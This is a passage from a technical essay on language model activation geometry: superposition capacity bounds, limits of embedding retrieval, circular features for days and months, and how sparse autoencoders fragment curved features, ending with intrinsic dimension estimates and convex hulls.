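- with linear decoding, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ are enough, and at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ are necessary.

For a fixed number $k$ of active features, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, whether decoding is linear or non-linear. But doubling $k$ roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for non-linear decoding and quadruples the number needed for linear decoding. Adding an offset and a ReLU to the linear probe does not change the order of the lower bound. Getting below that bound would take a more elaborate decoder.

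The proof that $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough uses the coin-flip vectors, with each feature's representation vector also serving as its probe. If every overlap is below $\epsilon/k$ and at most $k$ features are active with values no larger than 1, the total interference is below $\epsilon$. Setting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ in the earlier count gives on the order of $k^2 \log m/\epsilon^2$ dimensions.

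The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every possible choice of vectors. Garg and colleagues arrange the numbers $b_i \cdot a_j$ in an $m \times m$ table. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each probe has to detect its own feature. The table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is at most $d$ because the vectors have $d$ coordinates. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if $d$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\epsilon/k$.

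One such pair would not be enough to exceed the tolerance, so the proof needs many that involve the same probe. It uses a network with one node per feature and a line between any two features that interfere by more than $\epsilon/k$. Every large group of nodes contains at least one line, so by Turán's theorem the network must have many lines in total. Some probe must therefore respond too strongly to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, and a text in which only $k$ of these same-sign features are active pushes the probe's reading off by more than $\epsilon$.

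### The count for 4,096 dimensions

Suppose each feature is either present, with value 1, or absent, with value 0, and a reading above 0.5 counts as present. Every reading is then correct if total interference stays below 0.5, which is guaranteed if no two directions overlap by more than $t = 0.5/k$. The random construction provides about $e^{dt^2/4}$ such directions. With $d = 4{,}096$, this gives:

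| Active features $k$ | Largest overlap $t$ | Features guaranteed | Typical interference $\sqrt{k/d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 28,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 13 | 0.05 |

The guaranteed number of features falls below 4,096 once $k$ reaches 6, so with ten active features it is smaller than the number that perpendicular vectors could store with no interference at all. A better construction might raise the guarantee, but the lower bound means that no construction can avoid the nearly quadratic dependence on $k$. A paragraph of ordinary text probably has more than ten active features, so these figures don't support the common claim that a model can store an exponential number of features, at least not with a guarantee for every possible text.

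The guarantee is weak because it covers the worst case, in which all the active features push a reading in the same direction. Typically, the overlaps have different signs and partly cancel, so their sum is around $\sqrt{k/d}$. With ten active features, that is only a tenth of the threshold. Consider 100,000 features with random directions. If 50 unrelated features are active, interference has a typical size of 0.11, and only about one activation in three has any absent feature that registers as present. If 100 are active, the typical size is 0.16, and about 70 absent features register as present alongside the 100 real ones. Under these assumptions, the space can hold 100,000 features, but its capacity depends heavily on how many are active at once.

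Training rewards good performance on the training texts, so the typical figure is probably a better guide than the worst case to how much a model stores. The worst case still matters for unusual texts. Interference could add up when a text combines features that hardly ever occurred together in training, because training would have done little to prevent it.

### Features that occur together

Features in real text are related, which changes the best arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that their network tends to give perpendicular directions to features that occur together. If there isn't enough room, it places them side by side or merges them into one direction. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference.

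In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on word statistics from Wikipedia. They split the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block as a list of ones and zeros. A network was trained to compress each list into a few hundred dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each word's presence was a feature, so the researchers knew exactly which features there were, unlike in a language model.

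They found that interference can help the network reconstruct words. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so the network gave them overlapping directions, and the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". If all the months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, as they should, because a text that lists every month need not be about Christmas. The months formed a circle, as they do in language models. Related words also formed clusters, most clearly when the network had few dimensions. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but *weight decay*, a common training method that penalises large weights, brought them back. Giving each feature its own direction and filtering out the interference takes a total squared length of about one unit per feature. An arrangement that uses a few strong patterns in the data needs only about one unit per dimension, so weight decay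 favours it.

When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real texts, the network accounted for more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" was present, because words related to the band provided evidence. This context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the texts that contained "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative offset suppressed false alarms in similar texts that did not mention the Beatles. Helpful and harmful interference can therefore involve the same feature. With 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough to reach a threshold of half the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words required a non-linear decoder.

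Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is much simpler than a language model. If language models behave similarly, they can represent more features than the number calculated for random directions, as long as the features appear in their usual combinations. The extra capacity comes from correlations in existing text, so a model would be least accurate at representing unfamiliar combinations, such as a mention of the Beatles in a text about soil chemistry.

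### What one text embedding can retrieve

For text embeddings, capacity can also mean the number of different document sets that a search can return. Suppose a search returns the $k$ documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector (here $k$ counts documents instead of active features). A user might want any of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets from a collection of $n$ documents, but there may be some that no query vector can return.

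Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derive a limit by requiring every relevant document to outscore every irrelevant one by at least $2\gamma$. The query vectors for two different sets must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around them do not overlap. All the balls fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \gamma$, and comparing volumes gives

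$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

For a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, being able to return any pair of documents requires at least 12 dimensions, and being able to return any set of 100 requires at least 425.

Without the required gap in scores, about $2k$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents. For example, a system can return any pair if document number $i$ has the vector $(i, i^2, i^3, i^4)$. To return documents 3 and 7, it can use a query vector that gives document $i$ the score $-(i-3)^2(i-7)^2$, up to a constant that is the same for every document. Those two documents then score highest. But if there are a million documents and no vector may be longer than 1, the gap between the top two scores and the next highest shrinks to about $2 \times 10^{-26}$, far below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Capacity therefore depends on how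 finely a system can distinguish vectors as well as on how many dimensions they have.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, worked out how the gap $\gamma$ is related to the number of dimensions. Even with unlimited dimensions, the largest $\gamma$ possible for every set of $k$ documents is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. A gap of that order requires on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions, and that many are also sufficient. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, whose methods they use. Since it grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents, embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions can serve very large collections. The result also weakens the more alarming figures from Weller and colleagues. Their figure of 425 is based on a $\gamma$ of 0.1, but for sets of 100 documents the best possible $\gamma$ is about 0.05, however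 many dimensions are used.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, in which 50,000 short documents list what people like and the queries are questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each query has two correct answers, and the queries cover almost every pair of 46 documents. The best embedding model they tested found only 19 percent of the correct documents in its top 100 results, while an old keyword-matching method found 94 percent. The model's low score probably doesn't reflect a geometric limit, because when the researchers optimised the vectors directly, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of the 46 documents. On a version of the test with only those documents, models with up to 4,096 dimensions still placed at most 54 percent of the correct answers in the top two.

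In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the right query vectors exist, apart from whether a model can compute them from text. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, calculated a query vector that ranked the correct documents as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors retrieved at least 95 percent of the correct documents. The vectors that trained models computed from the query text rarely retrieved more than 50 percent, so the models had not learned to compute the better vectors that existed. One model learned the LIMIT training queries perfectly but found only 7 percent of the correct documents for new queries, although every one of those documents had appeared in training.

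### Unused capacity

An activation space can likewise hold features that the model has not learned. A direction becomes a feature only if the model's weights make activations vary along it with some property of the text, and it affects the model's output only if later weights respond to it. The capacity theorems show that suitable directions exist, but they don't show whether training finds them or what they would represent. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer with $d_2$ units applies only $d_2$ linear probes to the previous layer, however many features could be read from it.

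A model's weights also limit how many features it can learn. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has about $10^{11}$ bits in which to store everything it has learned. That is too few for separately learned detectors for $6 \times 10^{27}$ features, so nearly all the directions in that count would have no meaning.

Spare capacity leaves room for more features, but it does not contain undiscovered knowledge. An unused direction shows at most that the model could have learned something else. Evidence of an undiscovered concept would have to come from a direction the model uses, along which its activations vary with a pattern in the text that researchers have not yet identified.

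## Features that are curves or surfaces, and what sparse autoencoders miss

In the capacity results of the previous section, every feature had its own direction. The day of the week is hard to represent that way. Along a single direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends although they are neighbours. Seven unrelated directions would avoid that problem but would not show that Tuesday is closer to Wednesday than to Saturday. Language models instead place the days on a loop, which takes two dimensions. A loop is a *manifold*, the general term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues. Sparse autoencoders represent activations using single directions, so they split such a shape into pieces, and a piece that looks like an unknown feature may be part of a familiar one.

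### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for multi-dimensional features without choosing the concepts in advance. They took sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped the dictionary directions by cosine similarity. They reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape the points formed. In both models, the days of the week formed a circle in the right order in one group, and the months did the same in another. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

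A cloud of points in two dimensions may still be two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature *reducible* if rotating and shifting the space splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A circle does not split in either way, because one coordinate limits the other to two possible values and both are nonzero at most points. The researchers scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on these criteria, and the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They could not tell whether some of the other high-scoring groups were features they had failed to interpret.

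To test whether a model uses its circle, they gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and similar ones about months. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 day questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the word "Monday" to a unit circle and replaced Monday's point with that of another day. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that only the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation. They also inserted points at other angles and distances from the centre, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

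The model therefore uses the plane of the circle to get the starting day for the calculation. But it may not do the addition by moving around the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 day questions right. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work in which a model represented a cyclic concept on a circle but did not use that circle for the computation.

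### Why a concept would bend

Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics alone can produce loops and rippling curves. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distances along such a curve mean. They describe a feature as a set of values with a distance $d$ between any two of them, such as the dates of the year on a loop of 365 days. They first assume that each value $z$ has its own direction $\phi(z)$, a unit vector that changes continuously with $z$. The directions for a range of values therefore form a curve, and those for a cycle form a loop, however much either one bends.

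The second assumption is that for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on their distance: it equals $g(d^2)$, where $g$ starts at 1 and falls. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for a small step

$$|\phi(z) - \phi(z')|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

Any route along the curve consists of many small steps, so its length in the model's space is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times its length in the concept. The shortest route along the curve therefore corresponds to the shortest route between the values. The length of a straight line through the surrounding space need not be proportional to the distance between the values, because the assumption covers only values that are close together.

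Modell and colleagues also suggest why bending could be useful. Each layer begins by taking dot products, and along a straight timeline a dot product can only rise or only fall. A single dot product can therefore pick out the 1950s on a curve but not on a straight line. The more dimensions the curve bends through, the more functions of the year the next layer can compute with a single dot product. Their construction uses $p + 2$ dimensions to make every polynomial up to degree $p$ available this way. This explanation is compatible with the statistical one, since later layers could use a shape that arose from the statistics of text.

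The researchers tested the theory on colour names and dates in OpenAI's text embeddings and on years in GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve did not match calendar distances, but they did match distances in $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, which counts back from the release of GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. The researchers tried the logarithm after the plain calendar had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Dates also fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97, and colours fitted less well. None of these tests changed an activation to measure the effect.

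The same framework covers categories. Categories that are all equally far apart form a regular *simplex*, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and a shape with $n - 1$ dimensions for $n$. In a hierarchy, the distance between two categories is the length of the path between them in a tree, so breeds of dog lie closer to one another than to breeds of cat, and small clusters form inside larger ones. Modell and colleagues cite work that reports such trees in language models. Under the definition used by Engels and colleagues, breeds of dog are reducible, so a researcher could list them as separate one-dimensional features. Such a list leaves out which categories in a hierarchy are close to one another, though it loses nothing for a regular simplex because all the distances are equal.

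### Between Monday and Thursday

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees. Each day is 51.4 degrees from the next, so Thursday is at 154.3 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is $\cos 77.1° = 0.22$ from the centre. The midpoint of the shorter arc between them is at distance 1, between Tuesday (51.4 degrees) and Wednesday (102.9 degrees). Both midpoints lie in the same direction from the centre, so cosine similarity within this plane does not distinguish them. The midpoint of the longer arc, through the weekend, is Saturday.

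The points between Monday and Thursday therefore depend on the path taken. The straight midpoint represents every day poorly. It is 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday, and even Saturday, on the far side, is only 1.22 away.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. The most probable answer passed from one day to the next in order along the curve, whereas probability jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. In some tasks, unrelated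 words became more likely than any of the expected answers near the straight line's midpoint.

The researchers also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed, over the whole path, from those it produces without intervention:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

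They also ran the test in reverse, specifying a natural sequence of outputs and using an optimiser to find activations that produced it. For days, the fitted curve accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the resulting path, compared with 42 percent for a straight line. For ages, the curve accounted for only 47 percent and the line for 24 percent.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long random walk over them. The model had to learn the arrangement from the prompt, and its activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed only the predicted row, and moving along the other changed only the predicted column.

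Wurgaft and colleagues made their changes to Llama at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. At that depth, a blend of the activations for two days of the week turns almost directly into a blend of their probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues moved around the same kind of circle at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly in between. They also found that small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28 least at the seven days and along the lines from the centre through them, so they describe the shape as seven spokes rather than a ring.

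The model represents the time of day, but not in the space between neighbouring days on the circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late" slightly towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues found these shifts too, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly small shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A change of equal length in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

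Uncertainty between two days does not produce activations in the gap between them either. When a prompt was evenly divided, as in "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Thursday", the activation typically stayed near one day's spoke and moved closer to the centre, so it was at neither of the midpoints calculated above. In 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven possible days together. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

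Interpolation can therefore produce an activation with a well-defined position but no meaning, even when it follows the curve. This result comes from only seven days of the week and may not hold for continuous concepts such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave to later work. They also caution that low sensitivity is an imperfect sign that an activation is natural, and that part of the pattern comes from the scores of the day names themselves.

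### How a dictionary breaks up a curve

A circle lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions would be enough to describe it if their coefficients could be positive or negative. But the common training objective for sparse autoencoders, introduced earlier, favors learning many directions, because its penalty is proportional to the sum of the feature values. A point halfway between two perpendicular directions requires a value of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while a dictionary entry pointing straight at it requires a value of only 1. Engels and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a dictionary will tend to learn many directions around a circle, which is why they could find circles by grouping similar directions.

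Suppose a dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced directions for a circle and uses only the nearest one for each point. The average squared error, as a share of the squared radius, is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

With ten directions this is 3.2 percent, and with twenty it is 0.8 percent. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce its error by dividing the same circle more finely, without representing any new concept. Researchers call it *feature splitting* when a larger dictionary has several narrower entries where a smaller one had a single entry. Modell and colleagues conjecture that much of the splitting reported in language models comes from curves and surfaces.

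Rotating all ten directions by the same angle leaves the error unchanged. Two training runs with different random starting points could therefore learn different entries for the same circle and reconstruct it equally well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest that this helps explain why dictionaries differ between runs, though they did not measure how much of the difference it explains. An entry found in only one run is therefore not necessarily something the other run missed.

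They mainly ask how a dictionary represents a shape, and they distinguish three possibilities. *Capture* means that a small, fixed group of entries represents the whole shape. *Shattering* means that separate entries cover separate stretches of it and rarely activate together. *Dilution* means that many overlapping entries are active at once and no small group can represent the whole shape. In tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew the shapes, capture worked best when about four entries could be active at a time. Allowing fewer led to shattering, and allowing more led to dilution.

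Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They analysed only those that reproduced more than 85 percent of the variance. For shapes such as the days, colours, ages and temperatures, they selected the most useful entries one at a time and checked how much of the shape the selected entries could reconstruct. On average, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which indicates dilution. Among the entries for years, for example, some respond to the last digit and become active every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. Someone who saw only a last-digit entry, active in 1923, 1933 and 1943, would have trouble recognising it as part of a timeline.

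Many linear methods still work on these shapes. The shapes occupy only a few dimensions, so a linear probe can read a position on them, and a sum of dictionary directions can approximate them. Steering in a straight line also reaches the intended day if it covers the full distance. Engels and colleagues could even intervene usably on the plane they had found through a sparse autoencoder at layer 8 of Mistral. They measured success by how far the intended answer's score exceeded the original answer's. At layer 8 the margin was 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a margin of 2.32, while the directly fitted circle had no effect. Linear methods are less reliable for intermediate points and for interpreting a single dictionary entry.

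### Curvature and the remaining error

If splitting a curve more finely reduces the error, a sufficiently large dictionary might eventually represent everything. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied how quickly the error falls. They used 844 published sparse autoencoders that cover every layer of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their starting point was a law that researchers had fitted at a single layer of GPT-4:

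$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

$L$ is the reconstruction error of a dictionary with $n$ entries, of which $k$ are active on average. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and $B$ is the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. For GPT-4 with 50 active entries, $\alpha$ was 0.181, so doubling the dictionary reduced the first term by only 12 percent.

There are two geometric reasons to expect slow progress. First, halving the width of the patches doubles the number needed to cover a curve but multiplies the number needed to cover a 16-dimensional shape by $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, so the number of dimensions should affect how fast the error falls. Second, each patch is flat, and a curved shape departs from its tangent in proportion to the curvature and the square of the distance, so an error remains wherever the patches are not very small.

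Zaher and colleagues estimated the dimension and curvature of the activations at every layer and compared them with $\alpha$. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation in $\alpha$ across the 42 layers. Curvature also changes steadily with depth, so depth might have been the real cause. To check, they left out blocks of adjacent layers and predicted their $\alpha$ from the other layers. Dimension and curvature together predicted 83 and 96 percent of the variation in the two models, more than any formula based on depth alone.

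They then trained sparse autoencoders on 150 artificial shapes whose dimension and curvature varied independently. For shapes with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82 percent of the differences in how fast the error fell, and curvature only 9 percent. Curvature explained 51 percent of the differences in the error left at the largest dictionary size, and dimension 23 percent. The autoencoders reconstructed the completely flat shapes almost perfectly.

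The evidence for a permanent floor in language models is weaker. At most layers, the published autoencoders come in two sizes, which is too few to distinguish a floor from slow improvement. Training budgets also differed with dictionary size. Zaher and colleagues could estimate $B$ at six layers, and it was higher at those with higher dimension and curvature. They established that enlarging the dictionary helps less where the activations are more curved, but they leave open whether the wall in their title would persist for dictionaries of unlimited size.

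An autoencoder that misses only 15 percent of the variance still has a typical error about 39 percent as long as an activation's typical distance from the average activation. The error also has structure. Zaher and colleagues cite a finding that at the middle layers of the same Gemma models, the part of the error that is not a linear function of the activation stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows tenfold. They cite another study in which replacing an activation with its reconstruction harmed a model's predictions several times more than a random change of equal size. This harm alone does not show that the error contains unknown concepts. Features absent from the dictionary could cause it, but so could systematic distortion of features the dictionary does contain, for instance if approximating a curve with flat pieces moves an activation off the curve.

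### Unlabelled features

An *unlabelled feature* is one that the model uses but interpretability researchers have not identified. Fragments of known shapes are easy to mistake for unlabelled features, as are entries whose label is wrong or too narrow. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses what an entry can stand for by treating a concept as a set of examples. In the basic kind of sparse autoencoder, an entry is active wherever $w \cdot h + b$ is positive, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. One entry can therefore separate a concept from all the other examples only if a flat boundary can.

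On the circle of days, a single entry can select the weekend because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but it cannot select only Monday and Thursday. Two entries together can select those days if one is active from Monday to Thursday and the other from Thursday to Monday, because only Monday and Thursday activate both. Researchers who label entries one at a time would find two odd stretches of the week and miss the concept that the pair defines. Counting single entries and pairs, a dictionary with 32,768 entries has about 537 million combinations, far too many to inspect. Zhang and colleagues note that this number is only an upper bound on how many concepts the combinations could represent, since different combinations may select the same examples.

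Such combinations cannot represent some concepts. Suppose the activations for dogs lie in the middle of those for other mammals. A group of entries that are all active for every other mammal must then also be active for dogs, so it cannot represent "mammals except dogs". Zhang and colleagues say this problem is most likely in hierarchies, because separating a category from the rest of its parent category can require a boundary with a hole in it.

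A label also doesn't show what an entry would mean for an unfamiliar activation. An entry can separate dogs from everything else in the test texts and still cover a vast region, most of which contains no text. Its label describes only the small part of that region where researchers had examples.

The dictionary may also have no entry for a rare concept that the model represents. Training minimises the average error, and an entry that hardly any text activates reduces that average very little. In the circle example, going from ten directions to twenty reduces the error by another 2.4 percent of the squared radius, or 0.24 percent for each direction added. A new entry for a missing concept of equal strength removes all of that concept's error, but only when the concept occurs. Adding a direction to the circle therefore reduces the average error more whenever the circle's concept is more than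 about 400 times as common as the missing one. Weekdays could easily be that much more common than a specialised technical term. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about five times in the 500 million tokens that Bhalla and colleagues used.

Many researchers would reply that these are faults of today's dictionaries, which better methods will correct. So far, making dictionaries larger has brought slow gains, and all five designs that Bhalla and colleagues trained still broke shapes into overlapping pieces. Combining the pieces afterwards is more promising. They recorded each entry as active ($s_i = 1$) or inactive ($s_i = -1$) and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the combinations that occur:

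$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each entry is active. $J_{ij}$ is positive if two entries tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for the influence of all the others. Entries that share a shape should have a strong $J_{ij}$ of either sign. In a test on only nine entries, for colours, days and temperature, this measure grouped the right ones together, whereas cosine similarity between their directions did not.

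The method recovered the known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias when it was applied to a whole dictionary. It also found a shape the researchers had not known about, along which activations vary with the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is a convincing example of a previously unlabelled feature, but the concept is not new, because people have understood measurement error for centuries. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping as a workaround until someone builds a method that looks for shapes from the start. Such a method would still need examples of a rare concept to find it.

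## What it means for a region to be unexplored

A region can be unexplored in the sense that researchers have not identified its features, even if the model uses them constantly, on ordinary texts, for concepts everybody knows. People who speak of unexplored regions often mean instead that no prompt leads there, that training hardly covered the area, or that the ideas there are new. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is usually not evidence for another.

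### Five senses

Each example below is unexplored in one sense and in none of the other four, so no sense implies another.

- An *unreachable state* is an activation vector that no prompt produces. Take the activation at the end of "The cat sat on the mat" and shift it by a tiny random amount. Prompts can be listed one after another, while the vectors around a point cannot, so in exact arithmetic the shifted vector almost certainly belongs to no prompt. It still lies among well-covered activations and involves no new idea.
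- An *uncovered region* is a part of the space in or near which few or no training texts fall. Some vocabularies include a token for a username that hardly occurs in the training data. Anyone can type the name, and there is nothing mysterious about what it refers to.
- An *unlabelled feature*, as in the previous section, is one that researchers have not identified. Identifying it means locating it and working out when it is active. The feature for measurement error was unlabelled until Bhalla and colleagues found it, although ordinary scientific papers activate it and the concept is familiar.
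- An *unwritten combination* is a set of known concepts that no existing document brings together. Probably no document describes a left-handed beekeeper from Porto who repairs barometers. A prompt can do so, and its activations should lie close to those of many other sentences about people and their work.
- A *concept unknown to people* is a regularity the model has learned for which people have neither a word nor an understanding. Imagine that researchers find a direction that affects a model's weather forecasts. They have a formula that predicts from any text how active it will be, but they cannot say what the texts have in common. The feature is reachable, well covered and identified, and nobody understands it.

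The last example is invented. In practice, a feature for a concept unknown to people would usually be unlabelled too, because researchers label a feature by recognising what the texts that activate it share.

### Almost all of the space is empty

Each coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional activation is either positive or negative. This divides the space into $2^{4096}$ parts, about $10^{1233}$, one for each pattern of signs. A model that reads 15 trillion tokens in training computes about $2^{44}$ activations at each layer. Even if no two of them had the same pattern, they would occupy only about one part in $2^{4052}$. More text would not noticeably change this, so the existence of empty space is as uninformative here as it was for token embeddings.

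The result is very different if activations vary along only a few dimensions. With 20 dimensions there are about a million sign patterns, each containing some 14 million training tokens on average. Cutting each dimension into four sections instead of two leaves an average of about 14 tokens per region, and cutting each into five leaves 0.16. Whether a region counts as covered depends on the number of dimensions and how finely each is divided.

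### Measuring intrinsic dimension

The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the set. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many dimensions the space containing it has.

Researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. If points lie evenly on a $d$-dimensional shape, the number within distance $r$ of any one of them grows as $r^d$. When $d$ is large, a slightly bigger radius takes in many more points, so the second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest. The TwoNN estimator uses the ratio $\mu$ of these two distances:

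$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad \hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

The median ratio is 2 on a line and $2^{1/20}$, or about 1.035, in 20 dimensions. A more general estimator, GRIDE, compares the distances to the $k$th and $2k$th nearest neighbours, so researchers can vary the scale by changing $k$.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied GRIDE to five models with 4,096-dimensional activations. They gave the models 20-token excerpts from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text and recorded the activation at the last token. The estimated intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten and usually peaked in the first half of the network. Shuffling the words made the peak much lower, and untrained models did not have one. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports peaks of 19 to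 22 for six smaller models, close to the 20 in the calculation above.

Activations with a low intrinsic dimension can still spread across many directions of the space. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) also counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 99 percent of the variance. There were on the order of a thousand, and the count grew in proportion to the number of components in the model's activation vectors, while the intrinsic dimension stayed around ten. A strongly bent shape, like the curves in the previous section but with more dimensions, would produce this combination.

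Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend heavily on the texts. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got higher values for longer inputs, and higher values for nested clauses ("babbling that the politicians are doubting") than for the same clauses joined by "and". Vocabulary also affects the estimates. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that activations at nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than activations at prepositions in a plain comparison, but a lower one when they used 25 different words from each class, with 400 examples of each word.

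Activations at the same word cluster together. If a dataset contains $m$ examples of each word and the estimator looks at fewer than $m$ neighbours, it mostly measures how the activations at one word vary with context. With more neighbours, it begins to measure how words differ from one another. A single estimate for a whole layer therefore reflects both the shape of the clusters and their arrangement.

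Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, doubt that the estimators measure intrinsic dimension. On artificial shapes with many dimensions, the estimates fell far below the true value. They also proved that a layer that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor cannot raise the intrinsic dimension, yet the estimates for language models rise through the early layers. Strictly speaking, the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is zero, because the possible prompts can be listed one by one and any set of points that can be listed this way has dimension zero.

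These proofs concern infinitely small distances, whereas the estimators use distances between sampled texts. Over these larger distances, a layer can raise the apparent dimension by magnifying variation that was previously too small to affect the estimate. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how widely the variance spreads over directions. Either way, an estimate of 20 dimensions is a weak basis for calculating coverage. If activations effectively varied along 60 dimensions, there would be about $10^{18}$ sign patterns, and 15 trillion tokens could occupy at most one in 77,000 of them.

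### Interpolation and extrapolation

A different approach is to ask whether a new point lies between the old ones, which does not require choosing a resolution. The *convex hull* of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is the set of all their weighted averages:

$$\text{Hull} = \Big\{ \sum_i w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1 \Big\}$$

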